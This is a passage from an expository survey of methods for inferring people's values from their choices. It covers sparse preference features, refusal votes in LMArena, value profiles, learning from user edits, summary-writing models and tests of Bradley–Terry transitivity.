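Many of these features concern an answer's style more than its content. *DSPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in sparse features inside a language model. The features linked to preference mostly concerned aspects of discourse, such as tone, hedging and requests for clarification, and seldom specific content.

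LMArena's users voted against refusals more strongly than against any other feature on the list, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators favoured them when the request was violent or illegal. The two groups don't necessarily hold opposite values. For part of HH-RLHF, annotators compared how harmful answers were. LMArena's users vote on answers to their own requests, and someone whose request has just been refused has an obvious reason to pick the other answer. A developer who mixes the two datasets would still be training a model on contradictory choices.

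Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. In a typical pair, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, and the user voted for the other, which often complied. The researchers swapped the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs, making the refusal the preferred answer, and trained a small reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, was 46.2%, up 37 percentage points from 8.9% with the original votes. Its results on other subjects, such as maths, showed no detectable loss. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original votes had learned to favour unsafe answers. The model trained on the altered data still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

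A simple search for refusals might have found the same pairs, but with the sparse features nobody had to suspect refusals beforehand. Swapping the labels replaces the users' votes with the developers' judgement, so the altered data no longer describe what LMArena's users prefer. It also affects evaluation. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

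### Why a strong feature may not be a value

Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them. A reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal, so the features are useful for predicting how training might go wrong, but less useful for describing what people care about.

The result for sustainability, a change of −34 points, illustrates the difference. The comparisons suggest that annotators in Community Alignment rejected answers that brought up sustainability because they were off the point, rather than because the annotators disliked environmental concern. One user asked for help building a first website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Another wanted ideas for formal clothes and got advice about renting them to reduce waste. A general dislike of environmental concern would also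 be surprising, since 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to give lower scores to answers that discuss sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

Formatting is harder to interpret because users might really want it. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where people compare chatbots. Taken alone, one standard deviation more bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 56%. Headings, lists, emoji and code blocks often accompany bold text, and controlling for them reduced the figure to 19%. On the votes with complete measurements, also controlling for length, vocabulary and sentence structure reduced it to 11%, or a 53% chance. The figure for lists fell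 from 17% on their own to a statistically insignificant 2%. Movva and colleagues control for length but otherwise test each feature separately, so some of their 19 points for formatting may come from other features that accompany it.

Zilinskas and colleagues offer two explanations for the association that remains. Formatting may sway users regardless of content, or better models may write better answers partly by organising them more clearly. The votes can't show how much each contributes. If formatting were only a bias, removing its influence should make the ranking of models agree better with tests of their abilities. On seven such tests, agreement was slightly lower after the adjustment, though each difference could have been due to chance.

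An experiment could separate the explanations. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) compares each pair of answers to a treatment in a medical trial and the choice to its outcome, but nobody can observe what the same user would have chosen from a different pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to observing this by rewriting an answer to change mainly one feature, such as the amount of jargon, and asking people to compare the two versions. It collected human judgements on 100 such pairs for each feature. For the woman with the medical questions, an investigator could add a paragraph of harmless background to a short, cautious answer and see whether she still prefers the original.

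Even a feature proven to affect people's choices may not be something they value, since an answer's position on the screen can also affect choices, so the person's reason matters too. One annotator in Community Alignment, who had asked about a cycling tour, preferred an answer because its list format made the route easier to read and understand. This suggests that the annotator cared about ease of use more generally and would accept prose wherever it was just as clear. The Compar:IA votes loosely fit this idea. Bold text was associated with winning in eight of nine kinds of task, and the exception was translation, where emphasis has little purpose. But there were few translation votes, and the estimate for them is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

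An average can also hide differences in taste. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists had the largest negative effect, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer prose.

Length and formatting may matter to people because they take them as signs of other qualities, such as factuality or helpfulness. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants who, before rating any answers, had said how important seven attributes, including factuality and helpfulness, were to them. Length wasn't one of the seven, but it was more strongly associated with ratings than any other text feature. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. People also saw longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with more lists and headings as more helpful.

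Chen and colleagues then tested whether people reward what they say they care about. They chose a text feature to stand for each attribute, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. Overall, participants who considered an attribute especially important did not give noticeably more weight to its text feature, but they did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. People probably judge factuality by a mixture of signs, which one measurable feature represents badly. Relying on the text features alone would therefore have made stated priorities look almost unrelated to choices.

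An auditor could reasonably treat a preference for lists as evidence that people value clarity if changing only the format changes their choices and they say readability is the reason. If the auditor has only a regression weight, it is safer to say that users tended to choose answers with lists.

### From proposed reasons to named dimensions

*From Weights to Words* starts with reasons and works towards features. It can build its list from just a collection of options, such as films or chatbot answers, and needs no record of what anyone chose.

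1. It samples 100 pairs of options, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons why someone might choose each option, which gives about 1,000 reasons in all.
3. The model groups these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one dimension is emotional depth, which runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional".
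4. The model judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, for many pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the judgements into scores.
5. A regression finds the combination of numbers in an option's embedding that best predicts its score. This combination is a direction in the embedding space, so moving along it means, for example, moving towards films with more emotional depth.

After these steps, the system can place a new option on every dimension without asking the language model again. It can also describe a person by how much weight she gives each dimension. To estimate those weights, θ, it minimises

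−Σ log σ((2y − 1)·u·θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²

The sum runs over the person's choices. For each one, u lists how the two options differ on the dimensions, and y is 1 if she chose the first option and 0 if she chose the second. The first term is the usual loss for predicting choices badly. The second penalises large weights, so that a handful of choices can't produce extreme ones. The third penalises distance from θ̄, the weights estimated from her corrections. λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties, and if μ is 0, her corrections have no effect.

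Suppose the woman's choices show that her weights on caution and conciseness add up to 2, but not how that total is divided. Without corrections, the second term splits it evenly, giving each a weight of 1. She then keeps the statement that she values caution and removes the one about conciseness, which suggests weights of 2 and 0. If λ and μ are equal, the estimate becomes 1.5 for caution and 0.5 for conciseness. If μ is three times λ, it becomes 1.75 and 0.25.

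### Letting people edit the inferences

*From Weights to Words* tested the method in two experiments, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. In one, 450 people read moral dilemmas and picked the more ethical or understandable of two actions. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices, and each list had ten dimensions.

A third of the participants only made choices. Another third saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could keep or remove each one. The rest could move each inference along a five-level scale, which for films ran from preferring to skip something to loving it. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other 19.

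| Change made to the model | Moral dilemmas (percentage points) | Films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding people's decisions to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding people's changes to the level of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. The rows can't be added together, because each comes from a different group of people. The first row's baseline is also easy to beat, because random directions in an embedding space mean nothing. Principal components, the unnamed directions along which the options vary most, are a harder baseline. The named dimensions were more accurate than these on the dilemmas and about as accurate on films. The main advantage of named dimensions is therefore that people can understand them, and using them didn't reduce accuracy.

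The gains from editing depend on how much the model trusts the edits. The table uses values of λ and μ that the researchers selected after the experiment and tested on participants not used to select them. With the settings used during the experiment, the gains on the dilemmas were 1.8 points for keeping or removing inferences and 1.1 points for changing their level. On films, the gains were 0.1 and 0.5 points. Only the 1.8-point gain was significant. Editing helped most after the first few choices, and its advantage shrank as the number of choices grew.

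Each person in the editing groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their edits and one that didn't. All four groups preferred the edited summary on average and rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate. The preference for the edited summary was about twice as strong on films as on the dilemmas, although the edits had no detectable effect on accuracy at the settings used to write the film summaries.

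People endorsed the edited film summaries, but the summaries didn't predict their choices any better. People may have endorsed them because they recognised their own corrections. Or the edits may have captured something true that 20 choices between films were too few to reveal. A statement of someone's values should both explain her choices and win her endorsement, so an investigator has to check both.

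These results don't show how well the method works on chatbot answers, because the team built a list of 15 dimensions for them but didn't test it on people. Those dimensions overlap more than the ones for the dilemmas and for films, and they capture 6% of the variation among answers, compared with about 15% in each of the other two cases.

### What a fixed list leaves out

The 15 dimensions for chatbot answers include conciseness, structure and depth, but nothing like caution or factual accuracy. A model restricted to this list could attribute the woman's choices to conciseness but not to caution. It would then generate a statement that she values conciseness. The interface that participants used would let her remove that statement but not add one about caution.

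*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) fixes its list of 19 attributes before analysing any choices. Nine concern style and manners, such as humour, directness and empathy, and ten are the basic values in Schwartz's theory. A large language model rewrites Reddit comments to have more or less of one attribute, and small models learn from these versions to detect it. A preference model then learns how much weight to give each attribute when predicting votes in a particular community. Verbosity was the most important attribute in r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect thorough answers, and sarcasm was the most important in r/MaliciousCompliance, a forum for stories about taking revenge by following orders exactly.

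Across 45 communities, the model correctly predicted which of two comments had more net votes 84.9% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was 57.9%, so the 46.6% improvement reported in the abstract is relative. A version of the model without the attributes, also trained on Reddit votes, reached 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 points. Accuracy was 84.5% with only the style and manners attributes and 84.4% with only Schwartz's values. The values therefore added little beyond style and manners, and these accuracies are weak evidence that either set explains why people voted as they did.

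The formula makes all the attribute weights positive, so a large weight for sarcasm shows that the model relies on sarcasm in that community, but not whether members like it. The formula also makes the weights add up to 1, even if members care mostly about something outside the list of attributes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that preferences also depend on unlisted qualities, such as technical accuracy, and that no human annotators directly checked the attributes their models had learned to detect.

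Discovering features from the data avoids choosing the list by hand, but the features can miss whether an answer is correct and how it relates to the question. The embeddings that Movva and colleagues use probably don't capture correctness, which is partly why they removed questions with right answers. For medical questions, their method might find that users like direct advice without showing whether those users can tell good advice from bad. Their features also describe answers without the question, so the same weight for sustainability applies whether a user asks for green travel tips or for help with a website. Letting a predictor based on the full embeddings combine each answer with its prompt raised AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average gain over all the datasets was only about 0.01.

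A longer list of features doesn't necessarily predict choices better. Raising the number of features from 32 to 128 gave 72 distinct features on Community Alignment instead of 24, but it didn't improve predictions on average across the seven datasets. Anyone who publishes such a list should therefore report how well it predicts choices compared with a reward model trained on the same data. Where the gap is as wide as on HH-RLHF, the auditor could collect the comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly and the list doesn't, and ask the people who made those choices what they were looking for.

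## Inferring one person's values from a few signals

A dataset audit can draw on thousands of comparisons, but an assistant that adapts to one person may have only 20. Suppose a man picks the cautious answer in 14 of 20 comparisons (70%). The 95% interval for his true rate, meaning the range of rates that fit those choices reasonably well, runs from about 48% to 85%, so he may care a lot about caution or not at all. If he picks the cautious answer in 140 of 200 comparisons, ten times as many, the interval runs from about 63% to 76%, which is about a third as wide.

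The woman with the medical questions shows a stronger pattern, but even 18 out of 20 gives an interval from 70% to 97%. The earlier estimate that caution and brevity together are worth 2.2 points to her could therefore be as low as 0.8 or as high as 3.5. Dividing her choices by subject makes the estimates even less certain. If five of the 20 questions were about her child and she picked the cautious answer every time, the interval for those five would still start at 57%.

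### Starting from what other people chose

An investigator can start with an estimate, called a prior, and revise it using the person's own choices. A simple prior works like a set of imaginary choices. Suppose other users pick the cautious answer 40% of the time, and the investigator gives that average the weight of 10 choices, four cautious and six bold. If a new user picks the cautious answer twice, the estimate is (4 + 2)/(10 + 2) = 50%, which is more sensible than the 100% estimate based on those two choices alone. For the man, the estimate is 60% after 20 choices and 69% after 200, because the prior counts for less as his own record grows.

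The right weight for the average depends on how much people differ. If the investigator gave the average the weight of 100 choices, the estimate for the woman would be (40 + 18)/(100 + 20) = 48%. The assistant would expect her to prefer bold answers slightly more often than not, even though she picked the cautious one 18 times out of 20. A prior that is too confident gives the least accurate estimates for people with unusual values.

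*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compares two sources of priors. One is a hierarchical model, which uses other people's choices to estimate the average weights and how widely people vary around them. The other is a language model, which is given a description of the choice, and sometimes of the person, and estimates trade-offs such as how many Swiss francs a commuter would pay to save an hour. A formula converts these amounts into weights, which the system updates after each real choice.

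They tested both on seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 people in each test. Without any of a person's choices to go on, predictions from the language model's prior were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those from an uninformed prior. For trips in London, it predicted the means of transport correctly 62% of the time, compared with 78% for the hierarchical model and 25% for random guessing. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, the language model's prior was as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. On three of the seven datasets, its advantage in accuracy over the uninformed prior disappeared after a single real choice.

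The language model's guess can also mislead. For car buyers in China, it predicted the right car more often than the uninformed prior (44% against 36%), but it was confident in its mistakes and did worse on the measure that penalises confident errors. Priors fitted to fewer than about six surveyed buyers did worse still. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the language model for plausible ranges for each trade-off, they had to widen them about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from real choices.

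Giving the language model each person's age, income and circumstances raised accuracy by 7 to 15 points on three datasets but lowered it by 1 to 4 points on the other four.

### Describing a person in a few sentences

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, represent each person by a value profile, a short text about the values that seem to explain their ratings. One such profile includes "High tolerance for offensive language". The method uses two language models:

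1. The encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes the profile.
2. The decoder reads the profile and a new item, without the earlier ratings, and gives a probability for each rating the person might choose.

Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder. They left the encoder unchanged, partly to keep the profiles in ordinary language.

To measure how much a profile helps, they trained three decoders to predict a person's ratings: one with no information about the person, one with the profile, and one with the person's earlier ratings. They then compared the decoders' losses on new people. As in reward modelling, the loss is the average of −log P for the actual ratings. The profile's usable information is the drop in loss from the first decoder to the second, and it is compared with the drop from the first to the third. Suppose the loss is 0.69 with no information, 0.54 with the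 profile and 0.49 with the earlier ratings. The profile then provides 0.15 and the ratings 0.20, so the profile keeps 75% of the ratings' usable information.

On the four large datasets, profiles kept over 70%. One of these datasets treats about 4,500 values, rights and duties as raters instead of people, so the evidence about people comes from the other three, which cover political opinions, hate speech and toxic chatbot conversations. The encoder also received more ratings per person than most assistants would, on average about 20 for hate speech and about 200 for toxicity. Results were much noisier on PRISM, which has about six ratings per person.

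Profiles contained more usable information than demographics on four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was the survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology predict many of the answers. On the other four, all the recorded demographics together barely improved predictions.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested profiles shared by groups of people. An algorithm chose a few profiles from 100 candidates that together best predicted everyone's ratings, then assigned each person to the one that suited them best. Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on political opinions. Eight did about as well as individual profiles on both topics. For toxicity, the groups mixed people from different demographics. A new user with only a few ratings could start from the closest shared profile, which would act as a prior written in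 words.

The decoder seems to interpret profiles in their ordinary sense. When another model was given two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80–96% of the time. But a readable profile can still be wrong about the person, because several values may fit the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Given the woman's 20 choices, it could write either "values caution" or "values brevity".

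### Learning from edits

People often edit a draft for their own purposes, so an assistant can learn from edits without asking for anything extra. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe a method called CIPHER, which works in a loop:

1. The assistant finds up to five earlier documents similar to the new one and merges the preferences it inferred from them.
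2. It writes a draft that follows the merged preferences.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are substantial, a language model proposes a preference that would explain them. If the user changes almost nothing, the assistant stores the preference it has just used.

Step 4 treats silence as approval, which it may not be.

In the tests, GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful storytelling for news. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

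Two simpler methods inferred a single preference to cover every kind of document. On summaries, they led to 20% and 35% more editing than no learning. An assistant would make the same mistake if it gave the woman short answers about her mortgage because she likes short answers about ibuprofen.

Less editing doesn't prove that the inferred preference is right. For the version whose emails needed the least editing, the inferred preference was closest to the correct hidden one 36% of the time, against 25% by chance. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit drafts, and they changed CIPHER's drafts about twice as much as drafts from an assistant that knew the preferences. The researchers had assigned these people's preferences, so the study doesn't show how well the method infers the preferences people already have.

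### Checking each candidate preference

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, argue that methods like CIPHER often produce generic descriptions because they infer a preference in one step and never test it. Their method learns from examples of how the user did the same task, and it adds three steps:

1. **Refine.** The assistant does the task using its current list of preferences, compares the result with the user's version and revises the list. It repeats this up to three times.
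2. **Decompose.** It splits compound preferences into parts, so "short and cautious" becomes "short" and "cautious".
3. **Validate.** A language model scores each part against the user's other examples, from −2 (strongly contradicts it) to +2 (strongly confirms it). With at least two examples, the assistant drops any part whose average is below 0.25.

Suppose the woman has written four notes to her mother about medicines. "Cautious" scores 2, 2, 1 and 0, an average of 1.25, while "short" scores 2, −1, −2 and 1, an average of 0, so the assistant keeps "cautious" and drops "short". If it had treated "short and cautious" as a single preference, it would have had to keep or drop both. The check can separate the two here only because some of her notes are long and cautious.

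GPT-4o played the users in the writing tests. On a scale where 0 is an assistant with no preferences and 100 is one that knows the true preferences, PREDICT scored 73 and CIPHER 32. A stripped-down version of PREDICT that works like CIPHER but uses the new prompts scored 63. Rewriting the prompts therefore produced about three-quarters of the 41-point gain, and the three new steps together added about 10 points. Validation contributed 2 to 5 points, depending on the task. Decomposition made the results more consistent but did not clearly improve them.

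The assistant scored 78 when it saw the user's earlier texts without a description of preferences, and 91 when it saw both the texts and PREDICT's list. The list therefore misses some of what the texts contain, particularly about format, but it also adds something. It is also easier to correct than a folder of old emails. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, introduces a successor called PROSE, which is built around refinement and checking and improved on CIPHER's writing by 33%.

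### Looking for motives behind behaviour

The preferences in these writing tests concern style. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer why people do what they do on their computers.

1. Software takes screenshots for several days, and a language model turns them into factual observations, such as which tools the person used.
2. For each day, a second model groups observations that conflict with each other or form a pattern. It then writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group.
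3. The model groups the daily insights in the same way to find motives that recur across days.

The structure is a lattice because one observation can support several insights. For example, juggling administrative tasks suggests overcommitment if the person also volunteers for extra work, but procrastination if their urgent tasks are unfinished.

Nine participants rated the insights on a scale from −3 to 3, alongside statements from an existing method that mainly reports what people do. The insights scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37). They scored lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but the difference was just short of statistically significant. The 174 ratings are too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth did not reduce it.

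Participants may also agree with an insight because it would fit many people. One participant accepted the insight that they pursued several commitments without a single clear focus, which must be true of a lot of students. A stronger test would mix in insights inferred from someone else's screenshots and see whether participants could tell which were about them.

In another experiment, 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their tasks. On a seven-point scale, actions informed by the insights scored higher for meeting underlying needs than actions informed only by the task (4.60 against 3.84). Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is modest evidence that the insights help an agent choose what to do, even if some of the inferred motives are wrong.

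### Training the writer of the summary

No one can write the correct summary of a person for a model to imitate, so *RLPF* (2024) trained a model to write summaries that help another model predict what the user does next. Later methods build on this idea.

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS, which trains two models in alternation. A summariser reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary. A reward model reads the summary and two new answers, then predicts which answer the user chose. The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice, so training favours summaries that lead to accurate predictions.

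In a test with users who wanted to talk about either cats or dogs, an untrained summariser described a cat lover as someone who appreciates affectionate and playful pets. In another summary, it wrote that the user wanted short, factual answers. After training, the summariser wrote that the user was interested in cats, not dogs.

On simulated users who favoured either helpfulness or honesty, PLUS predicted about 69% of choices, compared with 58% for a Bradley–Terry model that treats everyone alike. PLUS matched a reward model that knew each user's true preference. The improvement was much smaller with real people in PRISM (62.9% against 59.8%), and PLUS did poorly on people who were not in the training data.

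Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, train a model called AlignXplore+ in two stages. In the first, a language model is given a user's history and the two options in a later choice, but not which one the user picked. It writes a summary relevant to that choice, which is discarded if it leads another model to the wrong prediction. A language model then merges the remaining summaries into one, which must lead to correct predictions for most of the later choices. AlignXplore+ learns to write summaries by imitating these examples.

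The second stage is reinforcement learning. Because the model will have to update its summaries, it also earns credit for writing one that is easy to build on:

reward for an early summary = r(early) + γ · average r(later summaries built on it)

Here r is the probability that a separate model assigns to the user's actual choice after reading the summary, and γ sets how much later summaries count.

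AlignXplore+, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 75.1% over nine benchmarks, compared with 72.1% for the model it was built from and 73.6% for DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger. Its summaries of choices between chat answers predicted news clicks 74.9% of the time, but its summaries of news clicks predicted choices between chat answers only 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues had to build these cross-domain histories from existing datasets, so the figures may not hold for real users. Still, a summary that works only for news probably describes someone's interests rather than their values.

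Both methods reward a summary for predicting a person's choices, whether or not the person would endorse it. For example, "clicks on stories about celebrity divorces" could earn a high reward even if the person wishes they didn't click on them. Training the summariser and the reward model together could also produce summaries whose wording only that reward model interprets correctly. PLUS seems to have largely avoided this, because its summaries also improved GPT-4o's predictions of users' choices.

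### How profiles go wrong and what users can correct

A generic profile, such as "values clear and helpful answers", fits almost everyone. Liu and colleagues found that language models often write such profiles when simply asked to summarise a user's history. The problem is visible when different people get similar profiles, or when swapping two people's profiles hardly changes the predictions. Letting users correct the profile helps little, because they have no reason to reject a true statement. It is more useful to ask users what they would give up for clarity, for example whether they would accept a longer answer.

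A model can fill gaps in the evidence with stereotypes. If it knows only that a woman asked about a child's fever, it might write that she puts family before her career. An investigator can look for stereotypes by checking which of the user's choices support each statement in the profile, and by changing only the user's age or sex to see whether the profile changes. If the assistant shows the evidence next to each statement, the user can easily spot and delete an unsupported one, but she can't do this when the stereotype is hidden in the numbers of a prior. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by groups they did not choose.

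Profiles also go out of date. Suppose the man who picked the cautious answer in 140 of 200 comparisons changes his mind and now picks it 30% of the time. After 20 more choices, six of them cautious, his full record still gives an estimate of 66%. Using only the last 20 choices gives 30%, but with an interval from about 15% to 52%. *POPI* (2025), another method that trains a summary writer, assumes that preferences are fairly stable and leaves changing preferences to future work. A short period of observation can also mislead. One participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues found that several insights described her only as she was during spring break. User correction is especially valuable here because she knows when her life has changed, so an assistant could date each statement and ask her to confirm the old ones.

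An accurate profile can expose more about a person than an inaccurate one, so checking a profile for errors won't reveal its privacy problems. One app used screenshots to infer that a participant judged himself by external measures, because he habitually checked Instagram likes, coding rankings and other people's salaries. He knew about each habit but had never connected them. An employer or advertiser who saw the inference would learn something he had never told anyone. Deleting the inference gives little protection if the app keeps the screenshots, because it could make the same inference again. Users need to be able to delete the underlying records and forbid certain kinds of inference. A profile shared by several people reveals less about any one of them, and an interview would let people choose which values to disclose.

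Corrections are also evidence, but they are not always reliable. In the editing experiments with *From Weights to Words*, they improved predictions about moral dilemmas more than predictions about films. People may also defer to a confident statement about themselves. One of Zhao and colleagues' participants read that the time he spent cooking with friends was in harmful tension with his research and wondered, "do I have a problem?" He agreed that the two competed for his time but rejected the judgement that this was bad for him. An assistant could have told him how often he cooked on days he had planned to work and asked whether he wanted to change that.

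## Testing inferred values on new choices

Saying that the woman with the medical questions values caution is a prediction about choices she has not made yet. An investigator can test it by writing down the choices they expect, collecting new ones and comparing the two. Most studies use held-out choices, which are kept out of the inference and used only to test it. This test is easy to pass, even with a mistaken account of her values. The list below runs from the weakest prediction to the strongest, with what a failure of each would show.

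1. The inferred values predict held-out choices better than chance, better than a guess at what most people choose, and better than a language model that knows nothing about her. If they don't, the inference has found nothing particular to her.
2. Her choices follow the pattern that the choice model implies. If they don't, the scores and weights are unreliable, though she may still hold the values.
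3. The method recovers values that the investigator planted in synthetic data. If it doesn't, nobody should trust it on real people, whose choices are harder to interpret.
4. The values still predict her choices after confounded features come apart, in new subjects and with other kinds of feedback. If they don't, the method has found a feature that merely accompanied the value, or a narrow preference.
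5. She recognises the values and endorses them on reflection. If she doesn't, the result may describe a habit, a temptation or a false belief.

### Baselines and a ceiling for held-out choices

If 85% of users choose the cautious answer about a child's fever, a profile that correctly predicts 85% of choices on that question may reflect only what most people choose. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measures how much this matters for survey answers. A language model read a detailed record of each person, including personality measures and economic preferences, and predicted that person's answers. Once the average answer to each question was subtracted, about 61% of the remaining variation was stable, and therefore predictable, and the rest was noise. The model explained 5.3% of the remaining variation, or about 9% of the predictable part.

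A language model judge with no information about the person is usually a harder baseline to beat, since its choices reflect many common preferences. But judges can be inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports how often judges chose A over B and B over C but C over A. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It's therefore safer to compare the inferred values with several judges, and to show each judge the answers in both orders.

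The comparison should use the same pairs for both predictors and count only those on which they differ. Suppose the inferred values predict 72 of 100 held-out choices and the judge predicts 66. If the two differ on 20 pairs, the values must be right on 13 of them and the judge on 7. A fair coin would get 13 or more of 20 right about 13% of the time, so the six-point lead could easily be luck.

Another useful baseline is a language model that sees the person's earlier choices and predicts the next one without stating any values. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests of travel and product choices, this baseline was never significantly better than updating an explicit choice model and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate, so making the trade-offs explicit didn't reduce accuracy in those settings.

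No method can predict choices perfectly if people contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The highest possible accuracy could still be above 68%. If a person chooses her favoured answer in each pair 80% of the time, she agrees with herself 68% of the time, but always predicting that answer would be right 80% of the time. If she instead has a settled view on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, she still agrees with herself 68% of the time, but the best predictor would be right only 68% of the time.

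The ceiling therefore lies somewhere between 68% and 80%, and the small sample makes that range uncertain. An accuracy of 70% could be close to the best possible or well short of it. People in the same study repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones (74% against 59%), and the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. That raises the ceiling but leaves out the close decisions in which people weigh one value against another. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that some annotators are more consistent than others, so the ceiling differs from person to person.

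### The log-odds test

Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, so A scores 2 points more than C and should win 88% of the time. In Xing's test, this means the log-odds of the first two comparisons should add up to the log-odds of the third.

If A beats C only 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.4 instead of the predicted 2. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the shortfall of 1.6 is about four times its standard error, which is strong evidence against the model. With 20 comparisons of each pair, the same shortfall is less than twice its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it.

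Weaker assumptions make weaker predictions about the same comparison.

| Assumption | How often A should beat C | Is 60% compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity: A should win at least half the time | 50% or more | Yes |
| Strong transitivity: A should do at least as well against C as in the better of the other two comparisons | 73% or more | No |
| Thurstone's model, with bell-curve noise | 89% | No |
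| Bradley–Terry model | 88% | No |

Changing the formula for the noise does not rescue the single score. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that strong transitivity holds in every model that gives each option one score and adds independent noise of the same kind. A result of 60% counts against all of these models, but it doesn't show that the people who chose were confused. Suppose four groups each have a perfectly consistent ranking:

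- 60% rank A first, then B, then C;
- 13% rank B first, then C, then A;
- 13% rank C first, then A, then B;
- 14% rank C first, then B, then A.

The first and third groups, 73% in total, choose A over B. The first and second groups, also 73% in total, choose B over C. Only the first group, 60%, chooses A over C.

One person can produce a similar pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles in preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons. The woman might judge by caution when two answers differ greatly in caution, and by length otherwise. An investigator can check whether a failure comes from pooling by running the test on each person separately, if there are enough choices, or by asking people to rank three answers at once. In the example, the rankings would reveal the four groups immediately.

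Chawla and colleagues applied the idea mainly to language models' own choices. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and, in moral dilemmas, people whom a runaway car could hit. The choices violated strong transitivity in ways that a single noisy ranking could not explain. They also fitted a mixture of rankings to existing human answers to the moral dilemmas, and the result was equivalent to about 2.6 equally common rankings. These answers came from many people, so the mixture may describe disagreement between people more than conflict within any one of them.

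Passing a transitivity test can also be weak evidence that preferences are transitive. Most tests start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will usually pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts by assuming that weak transitivity fails and looks for evidence that it holds. If the observed rates were 73%, 73% and 60%, it would take just over 100 comparisons of each pair to conclude with this test, at the usual 5% level, that the preferences are weakly transitive.

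In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) note that researchers rarely check the assumption that log-odds add up, and they found substantial violations in real data. Xing found a small but statistically significant misfit in Chatbot Arena votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three Arena models whose observed results form a loop, violating even weak transitivity. A few such loops among many models could be noise, so they are weaker evidence than Xing's test of the whole dataset.

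An investigator can test whether a model fits a large collection of options without many votes on each pair. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that if people compare every pair, the smallest detectable departure from the model scales inversely with the square root of the product of the number of options and the number of comparisons per pair. With four times as many options, a test can therefore detect departures half as large. This helps with a leaderboard, but not when an investigator has only 20 choices from one woman.

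### Adding another option

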